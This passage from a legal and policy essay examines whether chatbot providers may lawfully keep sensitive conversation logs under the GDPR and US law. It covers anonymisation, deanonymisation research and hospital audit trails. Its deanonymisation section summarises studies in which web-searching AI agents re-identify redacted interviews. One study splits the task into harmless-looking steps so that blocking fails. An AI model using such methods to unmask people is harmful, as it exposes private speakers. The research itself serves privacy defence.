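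The Court has not said how probable an inference about someone's beliefs must be for Article 9 to apply. Someone who asks when a cathedral opens may be a tourist, and a rule that treated every such question as a statement of faith would put nearly all conversation under Article 9. But providers have a problem even if these marginal cases remain unsettled. Dash and colleagues found sensitive data in ChatGPT users' records, as did Zaman and Hoque, so a company that stores all its conversations together is storing a mixed collection of the kind the Court described in the Meta case. Sorting the conversations first would itself mean processing the sensitive text.

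### Why legitimate interest is not enough

Every use of personal data needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. Storing the conversation so that Marta can reopen it is part of the service she signed up for, so the provider can rely on its contract with her. The chatbot can answer her without any safety review, so for that review a provider would normally rely instead on "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f). To do so, the provider must have a genuine and lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the user's own interests must not outweigh that interest.

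A provider's interest in finding out whether its chatbot encourages suicide is about as strong as a commercial interest can be. Necessity is harder to show, because the provider does not need Marta's named log if it could learn the same thing from scripted tests or from text that isn't linked to her. When courts weigh the provider's interest against the user's, they consider, among other things, what the user could reasonably expect, and Marta, writing at ten past two in the morning, probably did not expect anyone to read her messages.

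The judgment against Meta makes parts of this argument harder to make. The Court accepted that network security can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' rights when data is collected on Facebook's scale. It also held that passing information to the police is not, in principle, a legitimate interest of a private company, because it is unrelated to the company's business. A law requiring the disclosure would be a proper basis. Without such a law, a provider that wants to report a planned murder would do better to rely on "vital interests", another basis in Article 6, which covers other people's lives as well as the user's.

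Even a provider that clearly passes the balancing test has satisfied only Article 6. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9(2), and in a 2023 case about an employee's medical file (C-667/21) the Court confirmed that a company handling health data needs both an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception. The reasoning that supports most safety logging therefore does not make logs of belief and mental health lawful unless the provider can also show that an Article 9 exception applies.

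Regulators check whether companies have a legal basis for processing personal data. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, 5 million euros, partly because the company had not identified one.

### The exceptions a provider might use

Explicit consent is the most obvious exception. The user must expressly agree to a stated purpose and have a real choice. Someone who deliberately writes to a chatbot about suicide hasn't thereby expressly agreed that staff may read the message later, and accepting the terms of service as a whole doesn't count as express agreement either. On a strict reading of Article 9, the provider needs an exception even to generate the reply, so a careful company would ask for explicit consent before the first conversation and ask separately about safety review.

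Consent could work well for quality checks. A provider could ask users whether trained staff may read their conversations for 30 days to see how the chatbot responded, and many would probably agree. Consent works badly for detecting danger, because people can refuse it or withdraw it at any time, and a user planning an attack is likely to do so. Agreement from someone in a crisis may also not be a free choice. Users cannot consent for anybody else, so if a user writes about her husband's depression without asking him, his health data enters the log without his consent.

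The exception for vital interests applies only when the person concerned is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". Someone who types that she has taken an overdose and then stops answering would qualify. Marta was able to write for forty minutes, so she could presumably have answered a question about consent. Darren Zhou, who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend, was capable of consenting and would surely have refused. The equivalent basis in Article 6 has no such condition, so a provider may have a lawful basis for warning the police about a man's plan but no clear exception covering the psychiatric details in the same message.

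The exception for protecting life covers emergencies but doesn't permit a company to keep an archive of conversations. In a ruling on Article 6, the Court told Meta that an essentially commercial company can't invoke the protection of its users' lives in a purely abstract and preventive way. A log kept in case someone turns out to have been in danger relies on that kind of justification.

Another exception covers data that a company needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Once the Raine family sued, OpenAI could keep and use Adam's conversations for the case. Regulators disagree about claims that nobody has yet made. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has said that the same words in the rules on sending data abroad do not cover the mere possibility of future proceedings. Britain's regulator reads the exception more broadly,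 and gives the example of a hairdresser who tests a client's skin for an allergy to hair dye and keeps the result in case the client later claims for an injury.

A provider could reasonably compare its safety records to the hairdresser's record of a skin test, but that record is only one line about one test. The comparison supports keeping a note that the chatbot displayed a helpline to Marta at 2:14 a.m., and perhaps a flagged conversation in which the reply went badly wrong. It gives little support for storing millions of confessions because one of them may lead to a lawsuit.

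### Substantial public interest

Substantial public interest is the exception that best matches the purpose of safety logs. To rely on it, a provider needs a basis in an EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards, as Article 9(2)(g) requires. No EU law clearly authorises general chatbot providers to keep conversations about faith or mental health for safety. The AI Act's logging duties don't provide this authorisation, since they mostly apply to other systems and require records of events.

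The British government's own chatbot shows how an organisation divides up these grounds. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, a privacy notice last updated in October 2025, covers an experimental assistant that runs on Anthropic's Claude and answers questions from government web pages. Some of those pages name people and reveal sensitive facts about them. To filter them out, the service has to process them, and for this it relies on substantial public interest under a paragraph of the Data Protection Act 2018 on government purposes. (It calls its basic ground a "public task" but cites Article 6(1)(f), the provision on legitimate interests, apparently by mistake for 6(1)(e).)

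The service relies on consent to process data from the people who type questions. It keeps their conversations on its servers for 12 months, even if they clear the history on their own devices, and uses limited data to detect dangerous or malicious use. So a government department did not use the public interest exception for its users' chats, although it has a much better claim to act in the public interest than OpenAI does. The notice also cites only the ordinary consent in Article 6. If someone mentioned a depressive illness while asking the assistant about benefits, the Government Digital Service would also need explicit consent or another exception.

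British law does contain a rule that comes close to Marta's case and that a court could apply. The 2018 Act allows organisations to process sensitive data without consent to protect a child or an at-risk adult from physical, mental or emotional harm, if they can't reasonably obtain consent or if asking for it would defeat the purpose. The adult must have needs for care and support and be unable to protect herself. Marta might or might not meet those conditions.

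EU lawmakers have already written such a permission for detecting bias. The AI Act treats bias detection as a substantial public interest and lets companies process sensitive data for it under strict conditions. Roccia (2026), in *A view from Brussels*, reports that this year's amendments extend the permission from high-risk systems to others, where it is "strictly necessary". The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A similar article for detecting suicidal users, or chatbots that harm them, would give safety logging a firmer legal basis than arguments about legitimate interests.

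Providers of actual health care may be able to use another exception, Article 9(2)(h), which covers diagnosis and treatment under a duty of professional secrecy. A European equivalent of Grow Therapy's coach might qualify, but a general chatbot involves no professional who is bound by that duty.

Together, the exceptions permit a provider to review consenting users' conversations for quality, act in some emergencies, and preserve records for real disputes. They do not clearly permit it to keep every conversation about belief and mental health as a precaution. The Court of Justice has not ruled on how they apply to a chatbot's safety logs, and a court hearing a case involving a death might read an exception more broadly than its wording suggests.

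### How long the provider may keep the text

Under Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, a company may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of the processing requires. The GDPR does not set a number of days, so each purpose has its own retention period.

The most useful precedent is the Court of Justice's 2022 ruling on the Hungarian internet provider Digi (C-77/21). In 2018 Digi copied customers' data into a test database while it dealt with a server fault. It forgot to delete the copy, and found out more than a year later when a well-meaning hacker got into the database. The Court held that testing and repair could be compatible with the purpose for which Digi first collected the data, but that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the testing and repair required.

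Oversight logging is also a way to find and correct faults. If reviewers are checking how the chatbot handled Marta's mention of suicide, that purpose ends when they have graded the reply and the engineers have made any correction. This might take weeks, or months for a pattern that appears only across many conversations. When Marta deletes the conversation on the eleventh day, it no longer needs to be kept to show her her own history, and if the review depended on her consent, she can withdraw that too. OpenAI's 30-day deletion period is close to the month that the GDPR generally allows for dealing with a request.

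Anthropic's two-year retention of text flagged as breaking its rules needs a stronger reason. Rereading hard cases under revised criteria is one such reason, but it applies to some flags more than others. Its seven-year retention of safety scores would be difficult to defend for any score that reveals a health problem and remains linked to an account. Yearly totals are enough to show whether a classifier flags text more often than it did in 2026, so a company does not need to keep a record of Marta's flag until 2033 for that purpose.

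### The dispute over incidental sensitive data

AI companies say instead that they never wanted the sensitive data. It turns up in the huge quantities of text they need for training, and they can't reliably remove it.

The best legal support for this position is *GC and Others*. Four people had asked Google to remove search results about them, including an article that named one of them as a spokesperson for the Church of Scientology. If the prohibition on processing sensitive data had applied to search engines in full, Google would have had to check every page on the web in advance. The Court held that the prohibition applies to search engines, but only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, so Google had to examine a page when somebody asked it to remove a link. Developers argue by analogy that they should have to deal with sensitive data only when they find it or when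 somebody complains.

The analogy has some force for text copied from public websites, the subject of the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping. But the exception a scraper would most like to use covers data that people have "manifestly" made public, and an EDPB task force on ChatGPT noted in 2024 that public accessibility alone does not meet that test. The analogy is weak for conversation logs because Google did not write or solicit the article about Scientology, whereas a chatbot provider invites people to talk, asks Marta how long her doubts have lasted, and stores the answer in its own database.

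In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the matter by changing the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. A new Article 9(2)(k) would add an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers the treatment of such data the most politically sensitive part of the proposed GDPR changes.

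Supporters consider both changes overdue. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting them together, since a lawful basis for training is of little use if one stray sentence about someone's religion makes the whole data set unlawful. This serious concern follows from the Court's ruling on mixed collections. Opponents include EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. It accepts legitimate interest as a basis when companies apply the three conditions properly, but fears what the new article would add. In comments the Council of the European Union collected in the spring, Latvia objected that an exception for one technology would undermine a law meant to treat all technologies alike.

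### What the Council agreed, and what is not yet law

In April, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, rejected Article 88c outright, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October, however, the governments agreed on a position that accepts the idea under a new number, Article 88bis. The Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position, and document ST-14756-2026 sets it out.

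The Council narrowed the Commission's exception to Article 9. In the October version, as Cornelißen (2026) describes it in *Daten-Omnibus*, sensitive data may be present in training data only as an incidental remnant, and a company may not collect it on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

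The drafting history matters for conversations like Marta's. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a new draft in May excluded data collected through "prompts", the messages that users type, from the exception. The June draft, Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), worded the exclusion more generally in its introductory recitals. The exception would not cover sensitive data that people provide to an AI system while it is in use, or apply where a company needs the sensitive data for its purpose.

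Cornelißen does not mention the exclusion for users' messages in the October version, so it is unclear from his summary whether the exclusion survived. Either way, safety logs would have difficulty qualifying for the exception. A provider that stores a conversation because it mentions suicide keeps the health data deliberately and needs it for the review, so the data is not an incidental remnant. The exclusion matters more for training because, without it, a company might put years of old chats into a training set and describe the confessions in them as incidental remnants.

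The Austrian privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, worries about a similar possibility. In noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement issued two days after the vote, Schrems called the agreement "digital expropriation". The group objects that Article 88bis would make processing "in the context of AI" lawful almost automatically, without companies having to ask anyone, and would cover data people entered decades ago, for example in chats. It adds that the safeguards the Council mentions, such as the right to object, already apply under existing law.

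noyb is right about the safeguards but probably overstates the automatic effect. In Cornelißen's reading, the balancing test remains, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), to which the new article refers. The June recitals likewise said that a user's rights could override the company's interest, particularly if the user is a child. Still, a company that can point to an article naming AI as a legitimate interest will start the balancing in a better position than it does now. Since Article 88bis concerns the lawful basis and leaves Article 9 in place, it would weaken Marta's position mainly on the ordinary data in her conversation. If Article 10 doesn't cover the theft, that includes the 900 euros.

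Other parts of the October position also affect stored conversations:

| Subject | Law in force | Council position |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis for AI | Legitimate interests, if the three conditions are met | The same basis, now named for developing and operating AI |
| Sensitive data in AI | No general exception; a special permission for detecting bias | An exception for incidental remnants in training data |
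| Data with names replaced by codes | Can remain personal data | Not personal data for a third party who can't identify the person |
| Reporting a breach to the regulator | Within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | Within 96 hours, and only if a high risk is likely |

None of the right-hand column is law. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can begin only after the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February 2027. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, so noyb's remark that it passed with German support can be true only of the AI clause, if at all. Until the institutions agree, a provider has to justify Marta's log under the existing Articles 6, 9 and 10.

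### The United States

If Marta lived in Ohio, an American company could generally keep what she told it unless a particular law forbade it, whereas the GDPR requires a rule that permits the processing.

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, rarely applies to chatbot logs. It binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearing houses that process their claims, and companies that handle patients' records on their behalf. HIPAA protects what a patient tells her doctor about suicide, but not the same sentence typed into a consumer chatbot. The chatbot's provider is also exempt from the law's requirement to record who opens a file. An AI coach that a therapy company offers to its patients is more likely to be covered.

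The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers part of the gap through its power to stop unfair and deceptive business practices. Its leading case on counselling concerns BetterHelp, an online therapy company that promised to keep customers' health data private. The FTC said BetterHelp then gave Facebook, Snapchat and other companies customers' email addresses, IP addresses and answers from its intake questionnaire for advertising. One of its services, Faithful Counseling, was for Christians, so signing up there revealed both a person's religion and their wish for therapy.

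BetterHelp paid $7.8 million under the 2023 order, and the money went to customers. The FTC banned the company from sharing health data for advertising, required it to get express consent before sharing such data for most other purposes, and made it adopt a schedule for deleting data. The order binds only BetterHelp, but other companies use such orders as a guide. Its main effect on chatbot logs is to hold providers to their promises. A company that openly says its staff may read conversations has not deceived anyone, so the FTC would have to show that the practice itself was unfair.

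About twenty states have general privacy laws with special rules for sensitive data. Virginia requires consent before a company processes data that reveal religious beliefs or a mental or physical health diagnosis. Marta's lost faith might qualify, but weeks without sleep and thoughts of suicide are not a diagnosis. Colorado's law also covers health conditions. Maryland allows companies to collect sensitive data only where strictly necessary for a service the consumer requested, a standard the chatbot's reply would meet more easily than an archive of old conversations. All three laws make exceptions for protecting life and for dealing with harmful or illegal activity, so they leave more room for safety logs than Article 9 does.

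In California, sensitive data includes the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages, unless the business is the intended recipient. This protects a letter from the company that delivers it, but a chatbot's provider could argue that it is the intended recipient of a user's messages. California lists religious beliefs separately, so Marta would not need to win that argument.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act comes closest to the European rulings on inference. It covers health information that a company infers from non-health data, which the company may handle only with consent or when needed to provide what the consumer asked for. Consumers can sue under the Act, which most general state privacy laws don't allow. A suicide classifier's score could well be health data in Washington, as it could in the EU.

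Other states regulate mental health chatbots directly. Since May 2025, Utah has largely prohibited suppliers of these chatbots from selling or sharing what users type, with exceptions for running the service and for sharing information with a health provider if the user consents. The law does not stop the supplier from keeping the conversation. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Illinois law exempts religious counselling by clergy and does not cover self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. It probably would not cover a general chatbot that talked Marta through her doubts without claiming to treat her.

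## Whether removing names protects the speaker

A provider that can't find an Article 9 exception for keeping Marta's conversation might try to take it outside the GDPR by removing her name. Companies and courts often answer privacy objections this way. OpenAI and Anthropic keep de-identified copies of chats that users have let them train on, and an American court ordered OpenAI to give newspapers de-identified ChatGPT logs. Whether this protects Marta depends on what else the conversation reveals about her and who reads it.

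### De-identification, pseudonymisation and anonymisation

Removing names and other direct identifiers (de-identification) might leave Marta's first message almost unchanged, because she had no reason to type her own name.

Pseudonymisation replaces the link to the speaker's account with a code, such as "user 48213". The provider keeps the key that connects the code to her account in a separate, protected place. A reviewer can then see that two conversations came from the same person without learning who she is, and the provider can still find her if it has to.

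Anonymisation changes the data so that nobody can reasonably link it to the speaker, and the GDPR then no longer applies to it. The chance of recognising her must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) tell companies not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. The guidelines are a draft, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October as the last day for comments.

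The EDPB points out that anonymising a text is itself a use of personal data, so the provider needs legal grounds for it. A provider with no right to hold Marta's confession does not gain one by promising to anonymise it, although prompt anonymisation and deletion of the original count in its favour when a regulator weighs legitimate interests.

### The same record in different hands

The leading ruling is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, C-413/23 P), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, forced the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and later invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment on compensation. It passed 1,104 of their comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code that only the SRB could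 trace to the person who wrote it. Some commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

The Court first held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), says that opinions, as an expression of a person's thinking, are "necessarily closely linked" to that person. This reasoning would cover Marta's doubts about God as well as a shareholder's views on a valuation.

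The Court then held that the same record can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The comments remained personal data for the SRB because it had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided it could neither undo the coding nor work out who wrote the comments in some other way, such as by cross-checking them against other information. A method of identification doesn't count if the law forbids it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

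The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether it can itself identify the people concerned. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but courts interpret the matching parts of the GDPR the same way.

If the provider replaced Marta's account number with a code, the text would still be personal data for the provider, which has the key. It would also be personal data for a contractor reading on the provider's instructions, because the EDPB says that a company working on another's behalf must adopt the other's perspective. If a university received the coded text for its own research, the text's status would depend on whether the university could identify Marta, so it might be anonymous data there. But if the provider passed the text to somebody who could recognise Marta, it would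 be personal data for both the provider and the recipient.

The EDPB proposes that a data set is safely anonymous if it passes three tests: no record in it is unique, nobody can link a record to information elsewhere, and nobody can use the data to infer something significant about a particular person beyond what is generally known. A data set that fails a test needs closer analysis but may still be anonymous. A forty-minute conversation will almost always fail the first test, since no two are alike. The EDPB adds that a data set is anonymous only if everybody in it is protected, so one recognisable person among a million can bring the whole set under the GDPR unless the provider handles that person's record separately.

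### What a model can infer from scrubbed conversations

Zaman and Garimella tested how much a model could infer about people from chats that excluded their explicit statements about themselves (*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, 2026). They used the donors from Zaman and Hoque's count of health conversations: 456 ChatGPT users in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. The donors had also stated their age, gender and country.

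The researchers first used the model Llama 3.3 to remove messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then used it to predict each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. For 212 of the Indian donors, it also predicted religion, education, income and vote in the 2024 election. The researchers had asked these donors about caste too, but left it out of the test because they did not want to legitimise automated caste profiling.

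They compared the model with a program that always gives the most common answer and with XGBoost, a standard statistical method that used word frequencies, topics and writing style. The results are weighted F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. These scores combine how often the predictions for a group are right with what share of its members the model finds.

| Attribute | Donors | Commonest answer | XGBoost | Llama 3.3 |
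|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 1,057 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 1,057 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 1,057 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Education | 212 | None given | None given | 0.78 |
| Religion | 212 | None given | None given | 0.71 |
| Monthly income | 212 | None given | None given | 0.56 |
| Vote in 2024 | 212 | None given | None given | 0.52 |

The model predicted country well and gender fairly well, but on age it barely beat the simpler program. Some of its success on country is unsurprising, since most people who write to ChatGPT in Portuguese from these four countries are Brazilian. The paper gives two accounts of how the text was cleaned. The introduction describes removing named entities, such as places and organisations, but in the methods section, the software that finds them is used only for a separate audit. If place names stayed in the text, the country score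 is less impressive.

The religion score of 0.71 means little without a baseline. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, so if the donors resembled the country, a program that always answered "Hindu" would get the same score. The donors' YouTube searches gave a better score, 0.83, because many had searched for prayers and rituals. The model could choose only among Hindu, Muslim, Christian and other, so the test could not show whether it would detect someone losing her faith.

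The model wrote a short reason for each prediction, and the researchers analysed 600 of these. Four assumptions recurred: people with technical interests are men, people with technical skills are Western, people fluent in English are American, and people with modern interests are young. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but its errors were consistent with these assumptions. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men and 56 of the 697 men as women. It recognised only 53% of the Pakistani users as Pakistani, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being in that age group. It was correct for about a third of people aged 35 to 44, which is Marta's age group.

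Zaman and Garimella conclude that scrubbing does not make chat archives "non-personal", but this experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Someone who correctly guesses that an unnamed user is a Brazilian woman still doesn't know who she is, and the EDPB's test on inference concerns an identifiable person. Such guesses matter more when someone combines them with details that narrow down who the user could be.

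Their audit of the uncleaned messages gives a better idea of what a name filter leaves behind. Llama 3.3 found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Only 2% of those messages fell under personal identifiers, compared with 3% under religion, 1.4% under mental health, and 0.4% under criminal records. Religion therefore appears in roughly 1% of all messages, though this figure is probably too high because the model was told to assume that people were asking about themselves.

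### From a scrubbed text to a name

Naming the author is harder than guessing her country, but AI models that can search the web now sometimes succeed. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, and in some cases to the interviewee. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later went through all 1,250 and found 43 matches, or 3.4%.

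Nobody outside Anthropic can check those matches against the real names, so Wen and Li also made 822 artificial interviews, each based on a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. The best models named 47–48% of these people. The researchers then ran a common redaction program on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already named. At least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of them.

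The program had changed only 0.42% of the characters. It looks for names of people, places and organisations, but most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned with a project and a length of time. "Treasurer of my parish nine years ago" is a phrase of that kind.

These people all had a public presence online, so the 85.3% is weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary user. Evidence about more private people comes from search histories that AOL published in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) selected 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, leaving out people who had searched for their own names. An AI agent with web access traced ten of the histories to named people, and the researchers confirmed each match from public evidence. Any searches those people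 had made about illness, debt or a family crisis were then linked to their names too.

Wrong answers can also do harm. When Wen and Li's models had the right name in their search results but didn't choose it, they usually named another specific person. In Marta's case, that could mean accusing the treasurer of a neighbouring parish of theft.

AI companies may find it hard to block people from using their models to identify pseudonymous speakers. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Simon Lermen and colleagues, describes a method that links pseudonymous accounts to real people by splitting the work into summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless by itself.

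A provider that already holds conversations under a person's name could try to identify that person's anonymous chats without searching the web. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing numerical summaries of anonymous chats with those of known users' earlier chats. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, the method correctly matched at least one chat for up to 10% of known users, but also wrongly matched 10% of strangers. With equal numbers of known users and strangers, at least half the matches would be wrong.

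For programmers using coding agents, matching succeeded 50–75% of the time, though the test included only about 30 known users. Programmers often return to the same project. Someone who keeps returning to the same grief might be just as easy to match, but the study didn't test that. Rewriting the messages in a uniform style or replacing identifying details with placeholders made almost no difference.

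Redaction software may also miss names. Zaman and Hoque describe software that replaced names, locations and phone numbers in the donated chats with placeholders, but they list direct identifiers and precise locations among the risks in the cleaned text. Either the software missed some, or the model that scored the risk counted the placeholders as identifying details.

### Marta's conversation without her name

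Suppose the provider removes Marta's name, account number and internet address, but keeps the text and the date. Suppose also that 8,000 people live in her town and 150 of them go to Mass every Sunday. Five of the 150 have been parish treasurer, and one held the post nine years before the conversation. These numbers are invented but realistic. Someone could identify her from an old parish newsletter, without any AI. Without the date, "nine years ago" could fit any of the five.

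If software also replaced the names of the parish and the town with placeholders, a reviewer in another country probably could not find her. But the current treasurer, who has always wondered about a gap of 900 euros in the old accounts, would recognise her immediately.

The EDPB counts partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people who might identify someone, but they matter legally only if they could plausibly obtain the record or help someone who has it. In one of its examples, a research institute with strong security disregards people who know the patients, because they are extremely unlikely to receive the data even after a leak. By that reasoning, Marta's redacted text might be anonymous for an independent research team with good security, but not in a public data set that anyone in her town can download.

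To protect her from her own parish, the provider would have to remove much more. Each deletion makes it harder to check how the chatbot behaved:

| Detail removed | What a reviewer can no longer check | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Parish and town | Whether the helpline number was right for where she lives | Her country |
| Date | Which model and safeguards were running | The version number |
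| Treasurer, nine years, 900 euros | Whether the reply treated her guilt in proportion | "A small theft, years ago, from a group she belonged to" |
| Sunday Mass and loss of faith | Whether the chatbot misunderstood religious language | "A religious community", though this hides the tradition |
| Code linking her conversations | Whether her condition worsened over several weeks | None |

The provider would have to edit the chatbot's replies as well, because they repeat what she told it. With substitutes like these, a reviewer could still judge whether the chatbot responded properly when she mentioned suicide, but would have much less evidence of whether it understood her guilt. If the provider also destroyed the key, it could no longer contact her or send help.

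Another option is to replace true details with false ones. In Wen and Li's test, this cut the models' average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%, and no model identified the speaker in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details can also mislead a reviewer. If the 900 euros became 90,000, a gentle and sensible reply might look reckless.

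### Differential privacy

Many questions about a chatbot concern totals, such as how many people write about both lost faith and suicide in a week. A provider can publish such a total with differential privacy, the method behind Google's work on systems like Clio. Let *D* be the data with Marta's conversation, *D*′ the same data without it, and *M* a program that calculates a total and adds random noise. For every possible result *r*:

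Pr[*M*(*D*) = *r*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) = *r*]

The same must hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped. The designers choose ε, and if it is small, no result can reveal much about whether Marta's conversation was included.

If ε = 0.69, *e*^ε is about 2. Suppose the true total is 40 with Marta and 39 without her. The program adds nothing with probability 1/3, adds or subtracts one with probability 1/6 each, adds or subtracts two with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving at each step. If Marta is in the data, it publishes "40" with probability 1/3. If she isn't, it has to add one to reach 40, which has probability 1/6. The first probability is twice the second, as the limit allows.

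Someone who thought there was an even chance that Marta was in the total could therefore become at most two-thirds sure that she was. The published number would be off by about 1.3 on average, which hardly matters for a total of 40.

The protection weakens with each release. If Marta appears in ten weekly totals, the limit rises from 2 to 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. The provider must therefore restrict how often it publishes and how much each person contributes.

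The EDPB uses a similar comparison to decide whether an inference comes from a person's own data. If the inference works equally well without her record, it comes from general knowledge about people.

Differential privacy can't make one conversation safe to read, because it requires that the output be almost as likely if Marta had never written anything, and a reviewer grading the reply to Marta needs to see what she wrote. Software can rewrite a text with differential privacy, but Pham and colleagues note that this provable protection requires a careful trade-off with usefulness. Enough noise to make Marta's message look like anybody's would also remove her reasons for despair, so the reviewer could no longer tell whether the chatbot had answered them.

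## What hospital audit trails show about controlling access

If a provider keeps Marta's conversation in a form that reviewers can use, her privacy depends largely on who opens it. Hospitals have had this problem for decades. They must keep records of HIV infections, abortions and mental breakdowns, often for many years, and hundreds of employees may need to open a record at short notice. So hospitals give many people access and log each time someone uses it.

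### How an audit trail works

A hospital first sets permissions in its software by role, so a nurse in the eye clinic can open the records of that clinic's patients but not those of the psychiatric ward. Every employee needs a personal login, because a log entry under a shared account doesn't show who opened the record.

The system then adds a line to the log whenever somebody uses a record. The Dutch standard NEN 7513 sets a minimum of five fields, which the Dutch data protection authority listed in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), a decision to fine a hospital. The examples here are invented:

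| Field | In a hospital | For Marta's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Opened the medication list | Opened the full text |
| Date and time | 3 March, 14:20 | Tuesday, 10:40 |
| Patient | Patient number | Account or conversation number |
| User | The secretary at the keyboard | The contractor who read it |
| Responsible user | The doctor she was working for | The employee who assigned the review |

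The five items do not include the reason for opening the record, but a hospital can usually work it out from its other files. For example, a patient's appointment at the eye clinic on 3 March explains why the clinic opened her record that day.

In an emergency, staff may need a record that their role doesn't cover. Hospitals handle this with a procedure called "breaking the glass". At the Dutch hospital in the case, employees who searched for a patient outside their role saw a message warning that they had no authority to see the record and asking why they needed access. The message appeared again when they tried to open the data. They could then go ahead, and the hospital was supposed to check afterwards whether the reason was genuine.

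Somebody must compare the entries in the audit trail with the list of people who treated the patient and investigate any access by people not on it. Anyone without a good explanation may face a sanction, from a warning to dismissal.

### *I v. Finland*

The European Court of Human Rights' *I v. Finland* (2008) concerned a nurse with HIV who worked in a Finnish public hospital's eye clinic and was a patient in its infectious diseases clinic. Early in 1992, her colleagues' hints and remarks led her to suspect that they knew she had HIV. At the time, staff could freely consult the patient register, which showed diagnoses. After she spoke to her doctor that summer, the hospital limited access to each patient's records to the clinic treating them and registered her under a false name.

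In November 1996 she asked the county authorities to find out who had opened her file, and nobody could tell her. The system showed only the five most recent consultations, identified the department but not the person, and deleted this information once the file went back to the archive. She sued in 2000 and lost, because she couldn't prove that anyone had read the file unlawfully. The appeal court found her account of her colleagues' remarks credible, but ordered her to pay the hospital's legal costs.

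The European Court ruled unanimously that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court never established that a colleague had opened her record, but Finland was at fault because the hospital had not secured the file as Finnish law required, and the Finnish courts had then made her prove access that only a proper log could have shown. She received about 34,000 euros, most of it for legal costs. The Court awarded nothing for the income she said she had lost or for the home she had sold because of the rumours, as it found the causal link too weak.

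The Court added that the hospital owed her "practical and effective protection" that would prevent unauthorised access, and that being able to sue afterwards was not enough. A log alone can't meet that standard, though it may deter people who know about it.

She complained more than four years after her suspicions began. Even a detailed log would have been useless to her if the hospital had deleted the entries after two years, so the retention period for an access log has to allow for how slowly people come to suspect something.

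### Haga Hospital

Haga Hospital in The Hague rarely checked its access log. The regulator found the logging itself adequate, according to SmartHealth's *AP privacy rapport wat ging er echt mis bij het HagaZiekenhuis* (2019). In early 2018 the hospital noticed that an unusual number of employees had opened the file of a well-known Dutch person. It counted 197 employees and concluded that 100 of them had no right to open the file, a figure it later corrected to 85.

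That was the only check Haga began on its own initiative between January and October 2018. It carried out six more because patients or employees asked. Its policy was to check one patient's record every two months, although in 2017 it had admitted 28,500 patients and seen 158,000 people for a first outpatient visit.

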